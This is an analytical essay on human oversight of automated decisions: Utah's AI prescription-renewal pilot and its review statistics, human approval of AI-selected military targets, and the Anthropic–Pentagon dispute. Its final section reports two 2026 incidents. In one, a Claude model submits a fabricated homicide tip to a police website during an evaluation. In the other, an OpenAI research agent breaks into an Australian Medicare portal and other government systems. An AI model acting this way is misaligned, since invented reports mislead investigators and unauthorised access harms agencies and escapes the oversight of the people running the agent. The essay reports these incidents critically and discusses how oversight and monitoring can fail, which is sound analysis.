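The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed even though its title calls it a draft. A patient opens an account on Doctronic's website, proves her identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a service that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.

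The system then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, recent illnesses, other medicines and any blood tests that the drug requires. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Doctronic's AI can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list of drugs it could renew had about 190 entries, from vitamin D to antidepressants and blood thinners. Patients have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals, and they can ask for a doctor at any point. A pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

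Much of this depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to report. A doctor at her usual clinic could look up her last kidney test, but Doctronic's system might have only what she tells it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and compared the benefits with how little information clinicians often have when they renew a prescription. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, listed "improved" requirements for health records among the changes to the pilot.

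### Three phases

| Phase | Cases in the original agreement | Doctor's review | If no doctor looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | The patient waits |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it | The patient gets the drug |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month | The patient gets the drug |

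In phase one, a doctor approves each renewal. From phase two, the AI works under a standing approval. Doctors would do the same amount of reviewing per renewal in phase two, so the change saves time for patients but not for doctors. Its other purpose is to test the system under real conditions while a doctor still reviews every case.

The drawback is that a doctor who spots a mistake in phase two has to undo it. If she reviews the case that evening, she can probably reach the patient before he takes many pills, but a month later he may have finished the bottle. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews.

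Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check only 10 per cent of cases in phase two, but the requirement to review all 1,000 probably still stands. The latest official text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, says that the AI may send renewals directly to pharmacists in that phase but doesn't say how many a doctor will review. It lists the changes to Doctronic's contract, and a smaller sample is not among them.

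About seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. Its initial term ended in late October 2026. According to the office's FAQ at that point, the office still had to decide whether to continue the pilot. The office does not appear to have announced an extension or a move to phase two since then.

In October, Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that Utah was expanding the wider programme with pilots for acne care and for physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

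### What 250 good cases can prove

Suppose doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error. If the AI's true rate of serious errors is p, the chance of meeting none in n cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance stays above 5 per cent until p reaches roughly 3/n. So 250 cases without a serious error are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2 per cent, or 1,200 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. With 1,000 such cases, the rate could still be up to about 0.3 per cent, or 300 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

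Even these limits are too low if the doctors miss errors. If they catch only half, 250 cases with no errors found are compatible with a true error rate of 2.4 per cent. Doctronic could measure the catch rate by adding invented patients to the phase one queue, such as someone on a blood thinner who mentions new bruises. Phase one is the right time to do this because the state is still deciding how far to trust the reviews.

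Under the original terms, the pilot could move to phase two after 250 cases, whatever the mix of drugs. If 2 per cent of renewals were for blood thinners, only about five of those cases would involve them, and five error-free cases are compatible with an error rate of up to 45 per cent. The office has since changed the rule so that each medication group moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only if the office approves.

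This is an improvement. In the example, Doctronic would have to handle about 12,500 renewals before the blood thinners reached 250. The FAQ does not define the groups, but if they match the classes in the original drug list, there are at least nine, and doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250. The office also removed two drugs from the list, butalbital (for headaches) and flecainide (for irregular heartbeats).

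The number is still the same for every group, although some errors are much worse than others. Suppose a doctor's review takes three minutes, costs $7.50 and catches 90 per cent of serious errors. If we ignore renewals that the doctor wrongly blocks, the cost formula from the loan example shows that the review pays for itself when the error rate is above c/(d·L).

| Loss from a wrong renewal | Error rate below which review no longer pays | Clean cases needed to show that the rate is this low |
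|---|---|---|
| $100 | 8.3% | about 35 |
| $10,000 | 0.083% | about 3,600 |
| $100,000 | 0.0083% | about 36,000 |

On these figures, 250 cases are more than enough for a vitamin supplement but far too few for a blood thinner, where a mistake can cause a stroke or a severe bleed. The FAQ says that the evidence the office requires "rises with the risk". That is the right principle, and the office could follow it by ending the doctor's review early for supplements and keeping it indefinitely for the most dangerous drugs, since $7.50 is little to pay to avoid a stroke.

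Utah set firmer pass marks for a second company, Legion Health, whose AI renews only psychiatric drugs for people already taking them. According to a comparison of the two pilots by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second. Doctronic's original agreement lists how often doctors agree with its system as something to measure, but sets no minimum.

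Legion's pass marks are less strict than they look, because a sample of 250 is too small to measure the disagreement rate precisely. A system that passed with four disagreements could have a true rate of up to about 3.6 per cent. But a numerical pass mark makes it possible for a company to fail, and the office then has to explain its decision if it lets the company proceed anyway.

### The first five months

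In May 2026 the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases. The first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91 per cent of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 9 per cent. A second doctor then looked at the cases the first had questioned. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97 per cent of cases. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give:

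| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither doctor accepted it | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 280 |
| Doctor agreed that more information was needed | 193 |
| Doctor thought the AI was too cautious | 87 |

In phase two, all 720 renewals would go straight to the pharmacy, including 65 that the first doctor wanted to hold and 22 that neither doctor would have accepted on the information available. These renewals are not necessarily dangerous, since a missing blood test may turn out to be normal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that Doctronic's own risk ratings for the disagreements ranged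 from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

The 97 per cent figure is biased upwards because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9 per cent of them, they would have raised doubts about another 59. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) gave only the 97 per cent figure and called the results "very reasonable". The 91 per cent figure is a fairer guide to what one doctor's review adds. Neither figure would meet the standard Utah set for Legion if the state counted Legion's disagreements in the same way.

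Some disagreement is normal, because doctors also disagree with each other. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed among themselves. That is a sensible comparison, but it can't reveal mistakes that the AI and the doctors make for the same reason, and the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient on blood pressure tablets has started fainting and the AI's questions don't bring this out, the AI and both doctors can agree on the wrong answer. Finding such errors requires a source other than the AI's interview, such as the patient's health record, a doctor's call to a random sample of patients, or later hospital visits.

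The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Their employer needs high agreement to leave phase one, so they had a conflict of interest like that of Cigna's medical directors. They asked for more information in nearly one case in ten, so at least some were evidently reading the files. Still, the company should not be the only source of the figures used to decide whether it can expand.

By the summer, the office had started an independent review. According to its FAQ, the office also verifies the companies' key figures itself, but the FAQ gives no results from the independent review. Those results should come before any move to phase two, because once doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, outside evaluators can no longer check how well the reviews worked in practice. They can only check how good the records are.

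The AI was also too cautious in 87 cases, or 31 per cent of those it passed to a doctor. These patients had to attend a telehealth appointment that the doctor considered unnecessary. The state called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare patients some appointments but weaken the existing evidence, because doctors reviewed the more cautious version. If a new version approved half of the 87 cases, some of the added approvals would probably be wrong, and the earlier results would not show how many. Doctronic also hopes to add drugs, including some injections for diabetes. Michelle Mello, a health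 law professor at Stanford, calls this kind of gradual change "scope creep" and warns that changes may get less scrutiny after a system has been accepted. At a minimum, the office should restart the count of 250 for any group of drugs that a change affects.

There is less evidence of benefits. The office has received encouraging anecdotes, for instance about help in several languages and at night, but planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. This order makes sense for safety, but it means Utah may have to decide on phase two without knowing whether faster renewals keep more people on their medicines.

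### When doctors see one renewal in ten

In phase three, doctors review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. If the AI made one serious error a month, it would take an average of ten months for one to appear in a 10 per cent sample, and 20 months in a 5 per cent sample. Over a year, the chance that the sample would contain at least one of the 12 errors is 72 per cent at the higher rate and 46 per cent at the lower. The reviewing doctor would also have to recognise the error.

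A sample of this size is better at detecting a sudden, widespread failure. If an update caused the AI to miss a common drug interaction in 3 per cent of renewals, and doctors sampled 100 cases a month, they would expect to see three examples in the first month. Doctronic could improve the odds of detection by sampling more renewals for riskier drugs, older patients and people who take many medicines, and by reviewing every renewal for a while after each update.

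Pharmacists and patients may also notice errors. Pharmacists can see that an AI generated the renewal and can question it. Patients can complain, and Doctronic has to report any complaint or harm it learns about. But patients are unlikely to complain that they are still taking a drug they no longer need. The agreement also does not provide for telling the original prescriber, who may be best placed to notice.

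Utah requires more of a newer pilot, run by Nolla Health, whose AI diagnoses and treats mild acne. At first, two independent doctors must approve every prescription. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95 per cent agreement across hundreds of cases, and the AI must never have missed a condition that should have made it stop. Any serious harm must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors then return to reviewing everything. This last rule is a good way to address the weakness of small samples, because one known error can bring back full review before a pattern appears. It seems more necessary for blood thinners than for acne cream.

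### The board that heard about it afterwards

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps the state regulate doctors, called for the pilot's immediate suspension and wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The board argued that renewing a prescription means reassessing the patient, checking for side effects and new interactions, and making sure the drug still works. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, it warned that patients who skip this may stay on "outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years".

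The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) refused the next day, replying that a licensed doctor was reviewing and approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. News From The States reported that the office could still modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch, and their suggestions had led to changes.

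The reply is a good argument against suspending phase one, because patients were getting renewals that a doctor had approved, and stopping the pilot would have ended the collection of evidence about the AI. But it does not address the board's objection to later phases, when the safeguard the state relied on will be gone. It also matters who reviewed the plan, because the office can choose its own experts, whereas the board exists to oversee medical practice and will hear from doctors and patients if things go wrong.

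A careful doctor may notice during a renewal that a patient's condition has changed. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, argues that renewals often require individual judgement, and John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". But clinics often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, while Doctronic's system asks about side effects every time. The system could therefore be better than what many patients get now, even if it is worse than a careful doctor. Comparing it with ordinary renewals, including those that busy clinics approve in seconds, would help to settle whether it is, but the state has compared it only with doctors who were reviewing its work.

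Relations have since improved. The board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office, and the state has asked it to help evaluate about 40 new proposals. But in June the American College of Physicians (2026) was still urging the board to press for stronger safeguards and preserve oversight by doctors.

### A name on every renewal

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, even one that no doctor has seen. The office says a doctor approves each renewal "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system". The companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or set aside their own money to pay claims. Their terms may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, whereas Anthropic's terms do disclaim liability for much of what its coding agent might do. Patients keep all their usual legal remedies.

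Medicine already uses standing orders, under which a doctor might authorise nurses to give a flu vaccine to any adult who meets certain conditions. The doctor does not meet the patients, but she is responsible if the conditions she chose were careless. A doctor who writes Doctronic's protocol could be responsible in the same way. Naming the doctor on renewals also lets an injured patient start with an identifiable doctor and company, without first having to work out why a model made a mistake. The doctor also has a reason to insist on a cautious protocol, because her name will appear on thousands of renewals.

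But the agreement removes much of the risk that would make naming a doctor matter. In it, the Division of Professional Licensing promises not to discipline a doctor for acting solely as the named prescriber of the AI's renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or other health care providers. This seems to cover exactly the renewals that no doctor reviewed. The FAQ says that the licensing standards for the professionals involved are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with that promise unless the office has since withdrawn it. Read literally, the no-contact condition also gives the named doctor a reason not to take a pharmacist's call.

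The exemption is fair to the doctor, since it would be wrong to take away her licence over a mistake she had no chance to see. But the state also uses her name as evidence that somebody is accountable, and her name can't show that a doctor made the decision if she is protected because she took no part in it.

She could still face a lawsuit, because the agreement binds only the state's regulators. A patient would normally have to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care, and a doctor who never saw the case could reply that she followed an arrangement the state had approved. The claim against Doctronic may be stronger, but Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that the courts have not yet worked out the company's responsibility, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. Such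 insurance usually pays only when the insured party is liable, so it provides money for a successful claim but doesn't make the claim easier to win. A company that insures itself can pay only while it is solvent.

Whether the named doctor is really responsible therefore depends on what she can do. She should have helped to write the protocol, or at least be able to change it. She should also see the complaints and the reviewers' disagreements, and be able to stop renewals of any drug that worries her. A doctor with these powers could reasonably answer for the standing approval, though not for each renewal made under it. Without them, she would be close to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they could hardly control. The agreement doesn't require the named prescriber to have any of these powers.

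The office also shares the decision to end advance review, since no group of drugs can move to phase two without its approval. Under the agreement, Doctronic must cover any losses the office and the licensing division suffer from claims over the pilot.

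## Approving targets in war

Nobody can reverse an air strike that has killed the wrong person, whereas a doctor who spots a mistaken prescription renewal in time can call the patient. But delay can also kill people, because a missile may hit a ship while an officer is still checking whether to shoot it down.

### From detection to strike

An attack usually goes through several steps, and software can do part of the work at each.

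| Step | What software can do | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Pick out a vehicle in drone footage or a phone in intercepted data | What to look for, and where |
| Identify | Score how likely a person is to be a fighter | Whether the evidence is good enough |
| Track | Follow the vehicle or phone | Whether it is still the same target |
| Select | Rank targets and estimate how many civilians are nearby | Whether to attack, and with what weapon |
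| Strike | Time the shot and guide the weapon | Whether to fire or call it off |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Whether to change the rules for later attacks |

Approval at one step does not cover the others. An officer who confirms on Monday that a man belongs to an armed group cannot know who will be at home when the air force bombs his house on Thursday, so somebody has to check shortly before the strike. Commanders also decide some things in advance for whole classes of target, such as how many civilian deaths they will accept. These standing approvals can matter more than anything the last person in the process does.

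The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to do what is feasible to verify a target. They must also call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.

### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The report, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender scored people on how likely they were to be militants, and that at its peak it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

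According to these officers, the army checked several hundred of the names by hand early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. An officer spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male, before authorising a bombing, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One officer told Abraham that he had contributed nothing except a stamp of approval.

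The errors reportedly included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had taken over a militant's old phone. Checking that the target was male would catch these errors only when the person was a woman.

The Israeli military denied the central claims. Its statement, published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), says that the military does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources, and that analysts must independently verify each target.

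The two accounts agree that analysts used a military tool that combined intelligence about individual people, but disagree about how much the analysts checked. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the sources are anonymous and their claims cannot be verified. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully assess the reports unless the military opens its systems to them. Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, compares the two accounts and asks whether a second check followed. If one did, the 20 seconds would describe only part of the review.

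Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. More time for review would not fix this by itself, since an analyst who studies the same faulty data for an hour may reach the same wrong answer.

### A hundred wrong names in a thousand

Suppose the officers' account is accurate and one name in ten is wrong. Out of 1,000 names, 100 belong to people who are not militants. If ten of those 100 are women, the 20-second check catches those ten and lets the other 90 through. The table compares this with slower reviews, using invented catch rates.

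| Review per name | Catch rate | Officers' time for 1,000 names | Wrong names approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | None | 100 |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 5.6 hours | 90 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 167 hours | 50 |
| 1 hour | 80% | 1,000 hours | 20 |

The ten-minute review would take about three hours and 20 minutes of work for each wrongly marked person it removed from the list. It is hard to think of a way to save a life that takes less work. Longer reviews can also block correct targets. If officers mistakenly cleared 1 per cent of the 900 real militants, nine would stay off the list, and some of them might go on to kill people. The review therefore needs to be accurate, but this risk hardly justifies skipping it.

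If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

Urgency, the usual argument for a short review, is a weak one here. The officers said that the army often preferred to strike suspects at home and used another system to learn when they had arrived. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes one of them as saying, "It's much easier to bomb a family's home." If the army could wait for a man to go home, it probably had ten minutes to check who he was.

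Much of the reported harm would have occurred even if every target had been correctly identified. Two of the officers told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. If so, a commander had decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable for a whole class of strikes before any officer looked at a name. The military says it assesses the expected civilian harm separately for each target.

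### Meaningful human control

Many critics of autonomous weapons demand "meaningful human control", the standard that DiNapoli would have the US military use instead of talking about loops. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase an influential definition in 2018. By "system" they mean the people and institutions as well as the machine, and they set two conditions:

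- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible for it, and to the relevant facts. If those reasons count against an attack, the system should not carry it out.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do. That person must also understand that others can fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

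If the officers' account is accurate, the 20-second approval does badly on tracking. The relevant reasons include whether the target is a fighter and how strong the evidence is, but the officer's decision depended almost entirely on whether the target was male. The officer would have approved him even if the file showed that he had bought his phone second-hand the week before. Automation bias could make this worse, because an officer who knows that the list is usually right has less reason to check.

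It is less clear whether the tracing condition is met. The officer did not know why Lavender had chosen the name, so he can hardly be solely responsible for the decision. But the commander who allowed the lists to be used this way reportedly knew the error rate and its consequences. If he also understood that he would have to answer for the strikes, he may meet the condition. Approving a policy that he could expect to kill people by mistake is more serious than misreading one file in 20 seconds.

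If the military's account is right, both conditions might be met, because an analyst who independently examined each target could take the phone's history into account and explain the decision afterwards.

Neither condition requires a person to act at the last step. A ship's defences could shoot down missiles automatically and still be under meaningful human control if they reliably distinguished missiles from airliners and a commander who understood them had switched them on. The definition's main weakness is that it doesn't specify how reliably a system must respond to reasons. A target list that is right nine times in ten responds to them to some extent, but someone still has to decide whether that is accurate enough to justify using it to kill people.

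### What the US directive requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses a different phrase. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. A weapon that can select and attack targets without further intervention once activated is autonomous, even if an operator can override it. For example, a weapon is autonomous if the operator approves only a model of tank and the weapon finds tanks of that model by itself.

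The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. But three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the military fields them. They check the testing, the legal review and whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this process when there is an urgent military need. Some defensive weapons are exempt, such as those that protect a base or a crewed ship from sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they target equipment, not people.

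A system like Lavender would probably not need this senior review. The directive allows software to identify, suggest and prioritise targets for a semi-autonomous weapon, as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. An officer who spent 20 seconds approving each name could count as that operator. The directive requires anyone who authorises the use of such weapons to take "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, but it does not specify how long they must take or what they must know.

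It also applies only to the Department of Defense and not to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, as Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic points out. According to Just Security, some weapons can already run fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The military could therefore stop requiring an operator's decision for these weapons without building anything new, although it would normally need senior approval first.

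On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the department how it would manage the risks of a revision that cut testing short or limited human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September. The department does not appear to have published a new version since then.

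Congress may also write the phrase into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and partly define the phrase, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it. The system would have to record how it selected targets, and the department would have to log failures and near misses. The draft would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

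The records could be the most useful part, because they would help investigators work out how often operators reject a bad target. But the draft does not require a person to approve each target. The Pentagon's testing office, which would have to check that the weapons work, also faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In 2026 Anthropic and the department fought over whether a supplier could set a stricter limit than the directive. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models in military operations since 2024 and signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

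In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Since the directive permits autonomous weapons, this would have let the military use Claude in them. Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The government also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

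Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws.

| 2026 | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Anthropic sues | Anthropic asks for review |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin issues an early ruling for Anthropic | |
| 8 April | | Judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| August | The court rules one designation unlawful | |
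| 25 September | | Judges uphold the other designation, 2–1 |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The San Francisco court called the government's record of its reasons "slim", but the D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk in the department's systems. The majority also held that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's job. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. The rehearing request was still pending then, and the exclusion upheld in September remains in force.

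The government holds that the military must control its own operations. After the April ruling, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that this control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who backed the government in court, accepts that a company may decline the military's business. But in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, he objects to one that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps "a private veto over lawful operations".

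Anthropic argued that the designation violated the Constitution and was retaliation for its refusal to remove the limits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it also argued that the department contradicted itself by calling Claude a security risk while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

Thayer has a point about who should decide, because voters can remove a president but not a company's board, and a contract term binds only one supplier. But his argument supports ending the contract more than punishing the company's unrelated business. It also works only if the government sets its own limits, and for autonomous weapons those limits currently rest on an undefined phrase in a policy that the department can rewrite. Trump's June memorandum may discourage other suppliers from setting limits themselves.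 According to Small Wars Journal, it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy.

### Should a person have to decide?

One argument for requiring a human decision appeals to dignity. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people, because a human ought to deliberate before killing someone. This objection would apply even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Critics can reply that artillery crews often kill people they never see, and that being killed by mistake is worse than being killed by a machine. The dignity argument also requires more than formal approval, since an officer who approves a target in 20 seconds has not deliberated much about killing that person.

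The legal argument for human approval is that the law of war requires judgement. Whether civilian deaths are excessive depends on what an attack is meant to achieve, and this can change within minutes. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers human judgement essential for complying with the law. A court can try a commander but not a program, so requiring a person to approve targets could help prevent a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for a death. But that person could become a scapegoat if they had no real chance to judge the target.

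The strongest practical objection to human approval is that it is too slow. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon is setting up this command to field cheap drones in large numbers and wants it operating by October 2027. Suppose 1,000 drones each find a possible target every ten minutes. If each approval took 20 seconds, 34 officers could handle the 6,000 decisions an hour. If each took five minutes, the military would need 500 officers. A large military could find that many, but they could not approve targets if the enemy jammed the radio link to the drones. Individual approval may also come too late against a salvo of missiles.

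Others argue that machines could be more accurate. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that they might follow the law of war better than soldiers, because they feel no fear or anger and do not have to shoot first to protect themselves. If an AI system were the better judge, adding a person could make the results worse, as Vaccaro and colleagues found in other fields. But accuracy depends on what a military uses the technology for. RUSI's article accepts that AI could improve targeting but concludes that Israel's use of it in Gaza was more about speed.

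Accuracy is also harder to measure in war than in breast screening, where researchers could wait two years and count the missed cancers. After a strike, an army may never learn whether the man it killed was a fighter, and it has little incentive to investigate. It could still test its reviewers beforehand by adding profiles of known civilians to a practice list and counting how many the reviewers approve as targets.

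These arguments support different rules for different targets. When the target is an incoming missile, delay is dangerous and a mistake is less likely to kill anyone, so a commander's standing approval can be enough. An army that has tracked a person for days has time for a proper check, and there is good reason to require one. The US military says humans make the final decisions when it uses AI tools in the conflict with Iran. If the officers' account is right, the Israeli army could have said the same about Lavender, so a useful rule would also have to cover what the person examines before approving a target.

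### The talks at the UN

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

Countries disagree partly about which standard to adopt. Many want a treaty that requires meaningful human control, while CNAS (2023) describes "appropriate levels of human judgment" as a centrepiece of the US position. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and limiting the rest. That would allow most missile defence but ban a drone that chose which people to kill.

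The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026, where governments could decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. No such treaty is yet in force, and one would bind only the countries that ratified it.

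If consensus fails, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty and would probably stay out of this one too.

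## Actions no one approved, and who answers for them

In the cases discussed so far, a person had approved either the output itself or the class of outputs it belonged to. In the summer of 2026, two AI agents acted on government websites in ways that nobody had approved, and the companies running the agents found out weeks later.

### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model left the name and contact fields empty.

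Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. The police did not explain why. If the filter flagged the tip because its contact fields were empty, a tip with an invented name might have got through.

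Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October and then found it in the website's records, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's report dates the notice to 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic said in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". It believes the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That may well be right, but a detective who received the tip could not have known it. The police objected that the model had presented something it had made up as if it came from someone who knew about a killing.

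Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. It is also changing its training and has built tools that blocked every case in the report in tests. Blocking known cases is a minimum, because the next mistake may look different. In another reported case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the final step.

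### An agent in a Medicare portal

A month before the tip, OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which ran without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament.

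OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four government systems in all.

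| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 18 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| Company finds out | 28 September | By 12 August |
| Company tells the agency | 7 October | 10 September |
| Days before the company knew | 72 | At most 55 |
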